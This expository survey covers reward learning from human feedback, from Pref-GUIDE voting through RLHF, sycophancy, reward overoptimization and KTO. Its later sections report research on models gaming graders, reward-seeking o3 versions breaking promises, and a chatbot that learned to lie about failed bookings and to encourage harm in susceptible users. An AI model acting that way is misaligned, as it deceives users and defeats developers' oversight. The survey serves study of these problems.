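An earlier project at DeepMind kept some of this information. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019), Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues asked people to watch recordings of a robot arm and draw a curve showing how close it was to finishing its task. People mostly agreed about which moments in a recording were better, but used the scale differently. The researchers therefore trained the reward model on the order of moments within each recording instead of the height of the curve. The one exception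 was the top of the scale, which they reserved for moments when the robot had achieved its goal. They also trained the model to tell these moments from the rest.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* likewise uses people's ratings only to rank behaviours, and it lets the rating categories change during training. Early on, several categories separate different kinds of poor behaviour. As the agent improves, these merge into one low category, to imitate how people adjust their standards. But the method's mathematical guarantees depend on the assumption that anyone who rates one behaviour above another really thinks it better, however far apart in time the two ratings were. Pref-GUIDE assumes this only for ratings given within five seconds of each other.

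### Fifty models vote

Some trainers were less attentive or consistent than others, and converting their scores couldn't correct that. Ji and Chen therefore combined the trainers' judgements in a second version of the method, Pref-GUIDE Voting. They first trained a separate reward model for each of the 50 people. All 50 models then voted on each pair of behaviours, and the share of votes became the label for a final reward model. If 35 models prefer the first behaviour, 10 prefer the second and 5 rate them about equally, the label is:

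(35 + 5 × 0.5) / 50 = 0.75

Each trainer's model counts as one vote, regardless of how much of the scale the trainer used. Shelton similarly gave each member of a household an equal vote.

### Results for the strongest 15 and for all 50

Each agent resumed from the state it had reached when its trainer left and trained on a learned reward for another 15 minutes in Bowling or 50 minutes in a maze game. The researchers averaged each result over five runs.

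With the 15 strongest trainers, individual conversion clearly outperformed GUIDE's regression in all three games. With all 50 trainers, it fell slightly below GUIDE in Find Treasure. Converting scores into comparisons therefore seems to have worked better than regression when the feedback was good, but it didn't reliably make up for poor feedback.

Voting gave the best results for both groups. In the two maze games, it beat a reward function that Zhang and colleagues had written to reward exploration and getting closer to the target. They had expected this function to be the upper limit of what human feedback could achieve.

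Voting also used far more human time. Individual conversion used ten minutes of feedback in each maze game, whereas voting used 50 × 10 = 500 minutes. That is more than eight hours, and more than the contractors spent on an Atari game in 2017. Ji and Chen didn't test whether combining 50 of GUIDE's regression models would have brought a similar improvement.

Voting worked about equally well for the 15 strongest trainers and for all 50. The researchers took this as a sign that voting filters out poor feedback. But their description suggests that all 50 models voted in both cases, so the two groups may have differed mainly in how good their agents already were when the trainers left. There is also little evidence in the votes that the strongest 15 were better judges. They made up 30% of the trainers and cast 29.9% to 31.0% of the winning votes, depending on the game, while the 15 with the lowest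 test scores cast 29.0% to 30.0%.

### Which parts of the conversion mattered

Ji and Chen removed parts of the method one at a time, using the 15 strongest trainers. Individual conversion worked noticeably worse without the allowance for ties. It also worked worse when the program compared scores from the whole session instead of from five-second windows.

The result for windows matters most here because both versions trained on comparisons made from the same scores, so the full benefit depended on which scores the program compared. Drift in trainers' standards would explain this, but short windows could also help for another reason. An attempt at a maze lasts up to 15 seconds, so a five-second window often covers a single attempt. Comparing scores from the whole session mixes easy attempts with hard ones, which could distort what the model learns even if the trainer's standard never changed.

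As an alternative to voting, the researchers tried training one model on everyone's comparisons at once. This worked better than voting in Bowling but worse in the maze games, where people's judgements probably conflicted more. Recording only which behaviour won the vote worked less well than recording each behaviour's share of the votes.

### How far the evidence goes

Ji and Chen kept the trainers, their scores and the partly trained agents the same, which isolated the effect of how a program uses live scores. But they didn't ask anyone to compare behaviours, so the experiment can't show whether people are more consistent when they compare, or whether they would have preferred the same behaviours if shown them side by side.

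Pref-GUIDE also doesn't show that drifting scores have to become comparisons. A program could instead subtract the average of the surrounding scores from each score and then use regression. In the maze example, if each window contains its two behaviours equally often, the average is 0.35 early and −0.25 late. After subtraction, circling scores −0.15, wandering averages 0 and searching scores 0.15, which is the right order. Ji and Chen compared their method with regression on the original scores, but not with a correction like this one. Yu and colleagues had already improved TAMER agents by rescaling each trainer's scores.

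The evidence that the trainers' standards drifted is mostly visual. Ji and Chen used an image-recognition network to place clips on a map, with similar clips close together, and coloured each clip by its score. Neighbouring clips often had very different scores, though this was less obvious in Bowling. They also showed pairs of similar clips from one trainer's sessions, at least 100 steps apart, with very different scores.

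These pictures show inconsistency, but lapses of attention could produce the same pattern. Drift would mean that scores for the same behaviour moved in one direction during the session, and the maps don't show when the trainer gave each score. Clips that an image-recognition network classes as similar may also differ in ways that matter to a trainer, such as whether the agent is turning towards the treasure or away from it. Yu and colleagues had stronger evidence of drift because their workers judged identical clips twice.

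Having several judges score the same periods can help distinguish a change in the agent from a change of judge. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied reviewers who scored recordings of an AI system that interviews job applicants. One reviewer was 0.79 standard deviations stricter than another, and when the stricter one joined, average scores levelled off even though the system was improving. Zhang and Esposito could correct for this because both reviewers had scored recordings from the same periods. But their correction assumes that each reviewer's strictness stays constant, so if both had become stricter together, the system would have seemed to get worse. In GUIDE, each person scored only their own agent, and only once. Asking trainers to rescore some early clips at the end of the session would have tested directly for drift in their scoring.

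## Language models trained on human comparisons

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI adapted the 2017 method to language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. People compared whole answers instead of clips. The researchers fitted a reward model to these comparisons, then trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

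Labellers compare finished answers and don't have to react quickly, so delay is no longer a problem. Most other problems of live reward remain in some form. In the early projects, two labellers disagreed on roughly a quarter of comparisons. People still miss errors, and models still learn to exploit the reward model. A new difficulty is that a single reward has to represent many people with different tastes.

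### From ratings to the best of four

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, first asked labellers to rate texts from 1 to 10, but gave this up for several reasons. Two good labellers often used the scale differently. If most ratings were 7 or 8, a careless labeller could give those numbers without reading and still pass the quality checks. The ratings also drifted during training as labellers adjusted to the model's changing output, though the researchers didn't publish the ratings, so we can't tell by how much. In tests with simulated feedback, comparisons were almost as useful as exact numbers.

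Labellers saw four texts and picked the best. They had to read the article or passage first, so judging four texts made better use of that time than judging two. With 5,000 of these choices, the language model GPT-2 learned to continue a story in a happier or more descriptive style. For summaries of news articles and Reddit posts, the researchers used up to 60,000 choices.

Each word the model writes is an action, but the reward model scores only the complete answer. The researchers subtracted a penalty from this score:

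reward = score − β × log(probability of the answer now / probability under the original model)

If β is 0.1 and the model has become 100 times as likely to write an answer, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 100 ≈ 0.46. The penalty keeps the text coherent and similar to text that labellers have judged.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used larger models and about 65,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. People preferred its smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to the wide range of requests that customers sent to OpenAI. Labellers preferred answers from the smallest of the resulting InstructGPT models to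 those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

These projects also moved further from live feedback. Ziegler's group collected judgements while the model was training. About two thirds of the time, people preferred its summaries to those from a model trained on judgements collected beforehand. But by the time quality checks caught a careless labeller, some of that person's answers had already influenced the reward model. The researchers therefore recommended collecting feedback in large batches between rounds of training, and Stiennon's group did so.

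Training without a person watching has its own risks. A programming error in the 2019 project reversed the sign of the reward. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. They suggested giving every labeller a way to stop a faulty run.

### Six pairs from four answers

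Ouyang's group asked labellers to rank between four and nine answers to each request. A ranking of K answers settles every pair among them, which makes K(K − 1)/2 comparisons:

K = 4: 4 × 3 / 2 = 6

K = 9: 9 × 8 / 2 = 36

Judging those 36 pairs separately would mean reading 72 answers instead of 9. But a ranking contains less information than the same number of independent pairwise choices, because anyone who puts A above B and B above C has already put A above C. Four answers can be ranked in 24 ways, so one ranking provides at most 4.6 bits, compared with up to 6 bits from six independent choices. With nine answers, the maximum is 18.5 bits, compared with 36.

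Each answer appears in K − 1 pairs. When the researchers first shuffled all the pairs together, this overlap made the reward model overfit in a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each request together and averaging their losses.

Suppose a labeller ranks four answers A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the reward model currently gives them 2, 1, 1.5 and 0. The loss for each pair is the Bradley-Terry loss used in 2017:

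| Pair | Difference in reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.31 |
| A over C | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| A over D | 2 | 0.13 |
| B over C | −0.5 | 0.97 |
| B over D | 1 | 0.31 |
| C over D | 1.5 | 0.20 |

The average is 0.40. The pair B over C has the largest loss because the model ranks those two answers in the wrong order. That pair therefore affects training more than any other, raising the reward for B and lowering the reward for C.

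### Reaction time and the missing zero point

TAMER had to estimate which recent action a key press referred to. When a labeller compares finished answers, the judgement refers to those answers whether it takes a minute or an hour. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues explain in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that separating feedback from training also means people needn't judge everything the agent does. In Ziegler's project, the model wrote 2 million texts during training, while people made at most 60,000 judgements.

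The lack of a fixed zero point also matters much less. Each answer gets one score, regardless of length, rather than a reward at every step, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change which answer is best.

Credit assignment is still necessary, but the labeller no longer has to help with it. As with clips, the reward model and the learning algorithm must infer from many examples which part of an answer made it better.

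### Judging decisions rather than results

In place of the total reward that the 2017 formula assumes, Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best ones. If chance plays no part in the task:

regret = best return possible at the start − (reward in the clip + best return possible at the end)

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) used a driving game in which the reward is −1 for each move, +1 for each coin and +50 for reaching the goal. Suppose a car starts ten moves from the goal, so the best possible return is 40. In one clip it makes three moves towards the goal, and in the other it makes three moves away from the goal and picks up three coins.

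| Clip | Reward in the clip | Best return afterwards | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −3 | 43 | 0 |
| Away from the goal, with coins | 0 | 37 | 3 |

The clip with the coins has the higher total reward, but the clip in which the car drives towards the goal has the lower regret. If people judge by regret, a program built on the assumption that they judge by total reward will learn too high a reward for driving away.

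Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people answer rather than the formula. Some participants saw the calculated reward or regret of each clip, and others were trained to judge by one of them. Both methods brought people's answers close to the chosen formula, but the first requires researchers to know the reward already. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect only in some settings. When people had to apply their training in a new domain, their answers fitted neither formula, possibly because the task was too tiring.

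For a language model that gives a single answer, the two formulas make the same prediction, because both answers being compared start from the same request and no further reward follows either one. If the best possible answer is worth 10, answers worth 7 and 4 have regrets of 3 and 6, so they differ by 3 in both reward and regret. The choice of formula would matter again if people compared unfinished parts of a long task, which is where Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be most useful.

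Labellers' intentions can also be misread because they may use their answers to teach the system. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people changed their answers when they believed they were teaching a system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to instil a norm. Sophie's trainers, too, used their feedback to teach as well as to evaluate.

### How often labellers agree

Unlike Christiano's group, the language-model researchers published figures on consistency. The last column of the table puts each group's agreement on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect agreement), so that choices among four texts can be compared with choices between two.

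| Task | Who | Agreement | Agreement by guessing | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four happy continuations (Ziegler and colleagues) | Labellers | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| Best of four happy continuations (Ziegler and colleagues) | Researchers | 62% | 25% | 0.49 |
| Best of four Reddit summaries (Ziegler and colleagues) | Labellers | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
| Best of four Reddit summaries (Ziegler and colleagues) | Researchers | 61% | 25% | 0.48 |
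| Better of two Reddit summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | Labellers | 72% | 50% | 0.44 |
| Better of two Reddit summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | Researchers | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| Answers to varied requests (Ouyang and colleagues) | Labellers who supplied training data | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
| Answers to varied requests (Ouyang and colleagues) | Other labellers | 77.3% | 50% | 0.55 |

On Reddit summaries, researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both projects, while labellers improved from 0.28 to 0.44. Stiennon's group gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, answered their questions in a chat room, and dismissed the least reliable. The summaries also differed, so this isn't a controlled test. But careful management probably accounts for much of the improvement, so comparisons alone evidently don't guarantee consistent judgements.

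An agreement rate of 72% is what we would expect if each person sided with the majority about 83% of the time, independently of the others:

0.83² + 0.17² ≈ 0.72

On that assumption, about one judgement in six goes against the majority. A dissenting judgement may be a mistake or a real difference in taste, and the agreement rate doesn't distinguish the two. When Stiennon and colleagues combined three labellers' choices, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. They still usually collected one judgement per pair, to cover more pairs.

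They also checked for drift. Most batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and those of one unchanging model, and the share of labellers who preferred each stayed roughly constant. Ziegler's 1–10 ratings had drifted in a similar task. The two results came from different labellers under different management, but we'd expect this contrast if a changing standard affects both summaries in a pair equally.

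### Agreeable answers and long ones

Comparing two answers removes the effect of how generously a labeller scores overall, but not the effect of a bias towards one of them, such as a preference for answers that agree with the user. Researchers call a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear sycophancy.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this bias in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset collected by the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. A single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by up to about 6%. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

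They then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its chatbot Claude 2. Each test began with a user stating one of 266 misconceptions. In 95% of cases, the reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction. Corrections that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. The researchers had selected each agreeing answer as the most convincing of 4,096 attempts, so the test was harder than ordinary use. People usually preferred the explained correction too, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise.

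Agreeing with the user isn't always a fault, since the user may be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) took this into account in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, where they analysed three collections of human comparisons, HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena contains votes from users of a public website, and the annotators for Community Alignment came from five countries.

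| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The overall preference for agreement was weak and often strongest where the user's claim was valid, but there were exceptions that varied by dataset. When users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the more agreeable answer had a 23.4-percentage-point advantage in Chatbot Arena but a 2.3-point disadvantage in Community Alignment. The bias therefore seems to depend heavily on who compares the answers and what they are asked to consider. Even a preference for justified agreement could cause problems, because a reward model trained on it might favor agreement in general.

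Today's chatbots can be far more sycophantic than these small differences suggest. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests of seven model families in which a simple statement of opinion led the models to agree with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average. But comparison data can't be the only cause. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in a model before its reinforcement learning began, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points just by putting a description of the user before the question.

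Reward models can also exaggerate people's biases. Stiennon's group asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits and other people to compare the two versions. When the edit made a summary shorter, people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model gave it the higher score only 62.6% of the time. Across all improving edits, the figures were 84.1% for people and 82.8% for the reward model. The summarization model trained with the reward model learned to write longer summaries, which accounted for about a third of its advantage over a model trained only on human examples.

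People may similarly favor confident answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that models trained with human feedback can sound confident when they are wrong, and that people may reward them for it.

### Answers that are hard to check

Labellers are paid to answer, whereas Cobot's users could stop responding when they got bored. But comparing text takes much longer than comparing clips. Stiennon's training data took thousands of hours to collect. Even if the total was only 2,000 hours, each comparison took almost two minutes on average, compared with three to five seconds for a pair of clips in 2017.

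Labellers under time pressure look for shortcuts. Ziegler's models learned to summarise mostly by copying whole sentences from the original text. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and the researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. The researchers suspected that some labellers only checked whether the text had been copied, which is much quicker than checking whether a paraphrase is correct.

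*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites an experiment in which people missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, even though they could take as long as they liked to look for them. The paper also notes that people paid per judgement have a reason to hurry, and that some now give the work to a chatbot.

AI companies have also replaced some labellers with AI on purpose. For Claude 2, people judged which answers were more helpful, while an AI judged which were less harmful. An AI judge doesn't get tired and can compare far more answers than people can, but its instructions can introduce their own bias.

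Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with values that sound desirable, such as empathy and social harmony. They selected 20 that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers, and wrote instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each one. They then trained a small language model using the judge's scores. After 1,000 steps, models trained with the emphasised values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. Randomly chosen values made models more sycophantic in some cases and less in others. The effect was modest even with values selected to produce it, but it shows that replacing the labeller doesn't remove the need to check for bias.

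### When training outruns the reward model

Reward models still become unreliable when the agent's behaviour changes. Stiennon's group trained several models to different degrees against the same reward model and asked people to judge their summaries. A little training improved the summaries, but much more made them worse, until people preferred the ones with lower predicted rewards.

Measuring this accurately would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. They treated its scores as the truth and used them to label which answer in each pair was better, then trained smaller reward models on those comparisons. Next, they selected answers that scored highly on a smaller model, or trained a language model to produce such answers, and scored the results with the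 large model.

The simplest method is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest predicted reward. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the output from the original model with the KL divergence, the average of the log ratio in the penalty above. For this method it is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the true improvement is approximately:

improvement = d × (a − b × d)

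The numbers a and b depend on the reward model. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25:

| Answers to choose from | d | True improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Picking the answer with the highest predicted reward from 60,000 answers is hardly better than picking it from four, because with so many answers the reward model often greatly overestimates the top one. Under reinforcement learning, the true reward follows a slightly different formula but also rises and then falls.

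Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing. In these experiments, penalising divergence from the original model had the same effect as stopping training early and didn't lead to a higher true reward.

Training the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that results from these methods followed almost the same curve, and that correcting for length didn't prevent the decline.

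Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In a simplified form, their upper limit is:

improvement ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of D and log M)

Here σ is the spread in the quality of answers, D is the permitted KL divergence and M is roughly the number of comparisons. The logarithm appears because the best of many random answers gets harder to improve on as more are drawn. If D isn't the constraint, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M from 6.9 to 13.8, so the limit on improvement rises by a factor of √2, or about 41%. The same reasoning suggests letting the model move further from the original only as log M grows.

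The derivation assumes that the quality of one answer is independent of the quality of another, which isn't true of real text. But the square-root pattern also fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons very well. Like Gao's, these experiments used a reward model as the judge, so they don't capture how people's judgements change.

### One reward for people who disagree

A live trainer usually taught one agent, whereas Ouyang's group pooled the judgements of about 40 contracted labellers, who compared answers to other people's requests. The resulting reward model predicted the choices of labellers in its training group 72.4% of the time and those of labellers outside it 69.6%. The small drop suggests these labellers had similar preferences, but they all came from the same few hiring channels.

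Pooling can erase a minority's preference instead of giving it less weight. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer a short answer and 40% a long one. The Bradley-Terry formula puts the short answer's reward log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, above the long one's. With the penalty that Ziegler's group used, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β). If β is 0.1 and both answers were equally likely at first, the short answer becomes more likely by a factor of:

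e^(0.41/0.1) ≈ 58

The model would then give the short answer about 98% of the time, although two in five labellers preferred the long one. Cobot avoided this by learning a separate value function for each user. This worked only for users who gave it plenty of feedback, and most chatbot users give very little.

When judgements are pooled, the choice of labellers affects how the model behaves. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, about half of OpenAI's labellers were from the Philippines or Bangladesh, and the selection process favoured people who agreed with the researchers. Selecting labellers this way raises agreement partly by excluding people who would have disagreed.

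### Pleasing the grader

Unlike a Tetris program, a capable language model can learn facts about how developers train it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether models use such knowledge to please their grader, the process that scores their output. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

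This is hard to detect, because a model that acts to satisfy its grader and one that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents in which the grader and OpenAI's leadership had conflicting preferences. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while the leadership valued honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

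They used two versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version depended far more on what it believed about the grader. The pattern also appeared on average across 14 coding tests, although its strength varied. In another experiment, gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 for a version trained to cheat on its tests.

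This problem differs from the one that positive bias caused in TAMER. An agent that went in circles to collect praise needed no representation of the person giving it, and less generous scores would have removed the incentive. A reward-seeking model can get the highest score from an accurate grader, because it may do exactly what the developers want for as long as it predicts that the grader will reward that. Comparing two of its answers wouldn't reveal the problem either, since both could be good.

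The experiment shows that models can become more reward-seeking during reinforcement learning without anyone training for it, but not that human comparisons have this effect, because the documents described an automated grader. Højmark and colleagues also point to more recent models, including early training versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 that speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers accordingly.

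## Thumbs ratings and graded scores return in language models

Some developers now train chatbots on users' thumbs up and thumbs down as well as on paid comparisons. Many also use scores from a program that checks the answer, or from an AI grader. All of these methods judge a single answer on its own instead of comparing it with another, so some problems of live human reward have returned. Users seldom rate answers, it is often unclear what they are responding to when they do, and they may reward an answer because it flatters them. Machine graders don't get tired or react late, but they make mistakes that a model can learn to exploit.

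### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. It completed the release the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, the company had noticed the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

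OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, published on 2 May, said that the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

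The company believed that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It didn't publish the weights it gave to its rewards, but an invented example shows how this can happen:

| Answer | Primary reward | Thumbs reward | Total with thumbs at 20% | Total with thumbs at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

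The primary reward is always higher for the frank answer, but training favours the flattering answer once the thumbs reward counts for more than 40% of the total.

OpenAI said that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, and that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. The company didn't report testing the same update without the thumbs reward, so we can't tell how much that reward contributed. Models trained on comparisons can also be sycophantic.

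OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway, because the small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, so a model that had learned to earn a thumbs up was likely to do well. It also looks at side-by-side comparisons by users, but these evidently didn't reveal the problem either. Part of the problem may therefore have been that users judged by their immediate impressions, whether they were rating responses or comparing them.

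### What users respond to

Paid labellers have to judge every item, see at least two answers to the same request and follow written instructions, while users choose whether to respond, usually see one answer and judge whether it pleased them. Cobot's volunteer trainers in 2000 were in much the same position as users and, like them, did not respond most of the time.

User feedback has an advantage, because the person who asked the question knows what they wanted. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, by researchers at Meta, argues that paid annotators may not share users' priorities. The researchers trained a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would receive a heart emoji. Only about 0.1% of messages did, so the team added examples with hearts until these made up a tenth of the training data. They labelled all messages without a heart 0, whether the user had disliked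 the message or just hadn't reacted.

They then trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight of this predicted reaction, and tested them on real users:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often gave a heart as they were leaving, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbot with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in message after message, and both chatbots trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. This is a credit assignment error, because the program credits the heart to the last message when the user may be giving it for the whole conversation.

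*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems in Meta's social chatbots. Users often gave a thumbs up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so the model that predicted their reactions favoured long answers over useful questions. Some kinds of conversation also received a higher proportion of positive reactions than others, which meant the model could predict reactions from the kind of conversation alone. The researchers kept comparisons by trained annotators as their main reward and used predicted reactions only to help select examples for further training.

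### Learning without a second answer

Developers want to use single labels, such as a thumbs up, because they are more plentiful, cheaper and faster to collect than comparisons. The standard Bradley-Terry method can't use them directly because it needs two answers to the same request. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that can, called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

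KTO trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model. For each labelled answer, it calculates how much more likely the model has become to write it:

r = log(probability now / probability under the original model)

The reference point, z, is the average of r over the answers the model now tends to write. It measures how far the model has moved from the original overall. With the default settings, each answer then has a value between 0 and 1:

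value of a good answer = σ(β × (r − z))

value of a bad answer = σ(β × (z − r))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how quickly the value levels off. Training tries to raise these values. Suppose β is 0.1:

| r | z | Value if labelled good | Value if labelled bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the first row, this answer has become much more likely while the model as a whole has barely changed, which is an improvement if the answer is good and a mistake if it is bad. In the second row, the model has moved just as far on its typical answers, so making this answer more likely is no improvement. To do better, the model has to learn what sets good answers apart. The reference point takes the place of a second answer, as the boundary between "good" and "bad" did in White and colleagues' formula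 for rating robot clips.

To test KTO, the researchers split each existing comparison into one answer labeled good and one labeled bad. They compared KTO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which also trains the language model directly but needs the pairs. KTO did as well or better on models with 1 billion to 30 billion adjustable numbers. In one experiment, they also trained a KTO model on only one answer from each pair. On a set of school mathematics problems, this model scored 50.0%, compared with 53.5% for the KTO model trained on both answers and 40.0% for the DPO model. On a test of general knowledge, all three scored about 58%.

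KTO can also work when one kind of label far outnumbers the other, as is common in user feedback. With one model, KTO still beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples and gave the rest more weight. But the labels came from datasets in which every answer already had a judgement, so the experiments don't show how well KTO works when users choose which answers to rate.

KTO largely ignores answers whose r is very far from the reference point. This protects it from some mislabelled examples, but it may also miss unusual ones that matter. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for single labels, and DPO for comparisons that contain little noise or contradiction. Other researchers have since used KTO to make reasoning models more factual, as *MR-Align* (2025) describes.

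### Learning to target susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when some users reward harmful answers. They had a chatbot talk to users simulated by other language models, trained it with KTO on the conversations with especially high or low ratings, and repeated the cycle. The chatbot began as a version of Llama 3 that already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of the tests.

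The researchers created four settings:

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a harmful desire, such as drug use | To encourage it |
| Booking | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To lie that it had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | The user trying something harmful and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
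| Politics | Agreeing with the user | To agree even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. At first every simulated user gave ratings that encouraged it, which isn't realistic for therapy, so the researchers repeated that experiment with a mixture of users. Most rewarded good advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them while still giving the others appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the descriptions didn't say that anyone was gullible.

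Harm to so few people is easy to miss. The chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't change after this training. Adding ordinary safety data didn't help much in the therapy setting, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. The researchers also had another model filter out harmful conversations before training. With this filter, the chatbot in the booking setting stopped lying about failed bookings, but it learned to discourage people from booking instead.

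The researchers wrote the rules by which the simulated users rated answers, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would reward such behaviour, but it does show that a small minority can be enough for a model to learn it. Williams and colleagues also note that paid annotators are harder to target than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, while users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation.

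### Checked answers and written rubrics

If a task has a known right answer, a program can assign the reward without human judgment. It can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one, or run code against a set of tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that the approach requires a correct answer to check against, which rules out much of what people ask chatbots. A model can also reach a right answer through bad reasoning, and it still gets the full reward if only the final result is checked.

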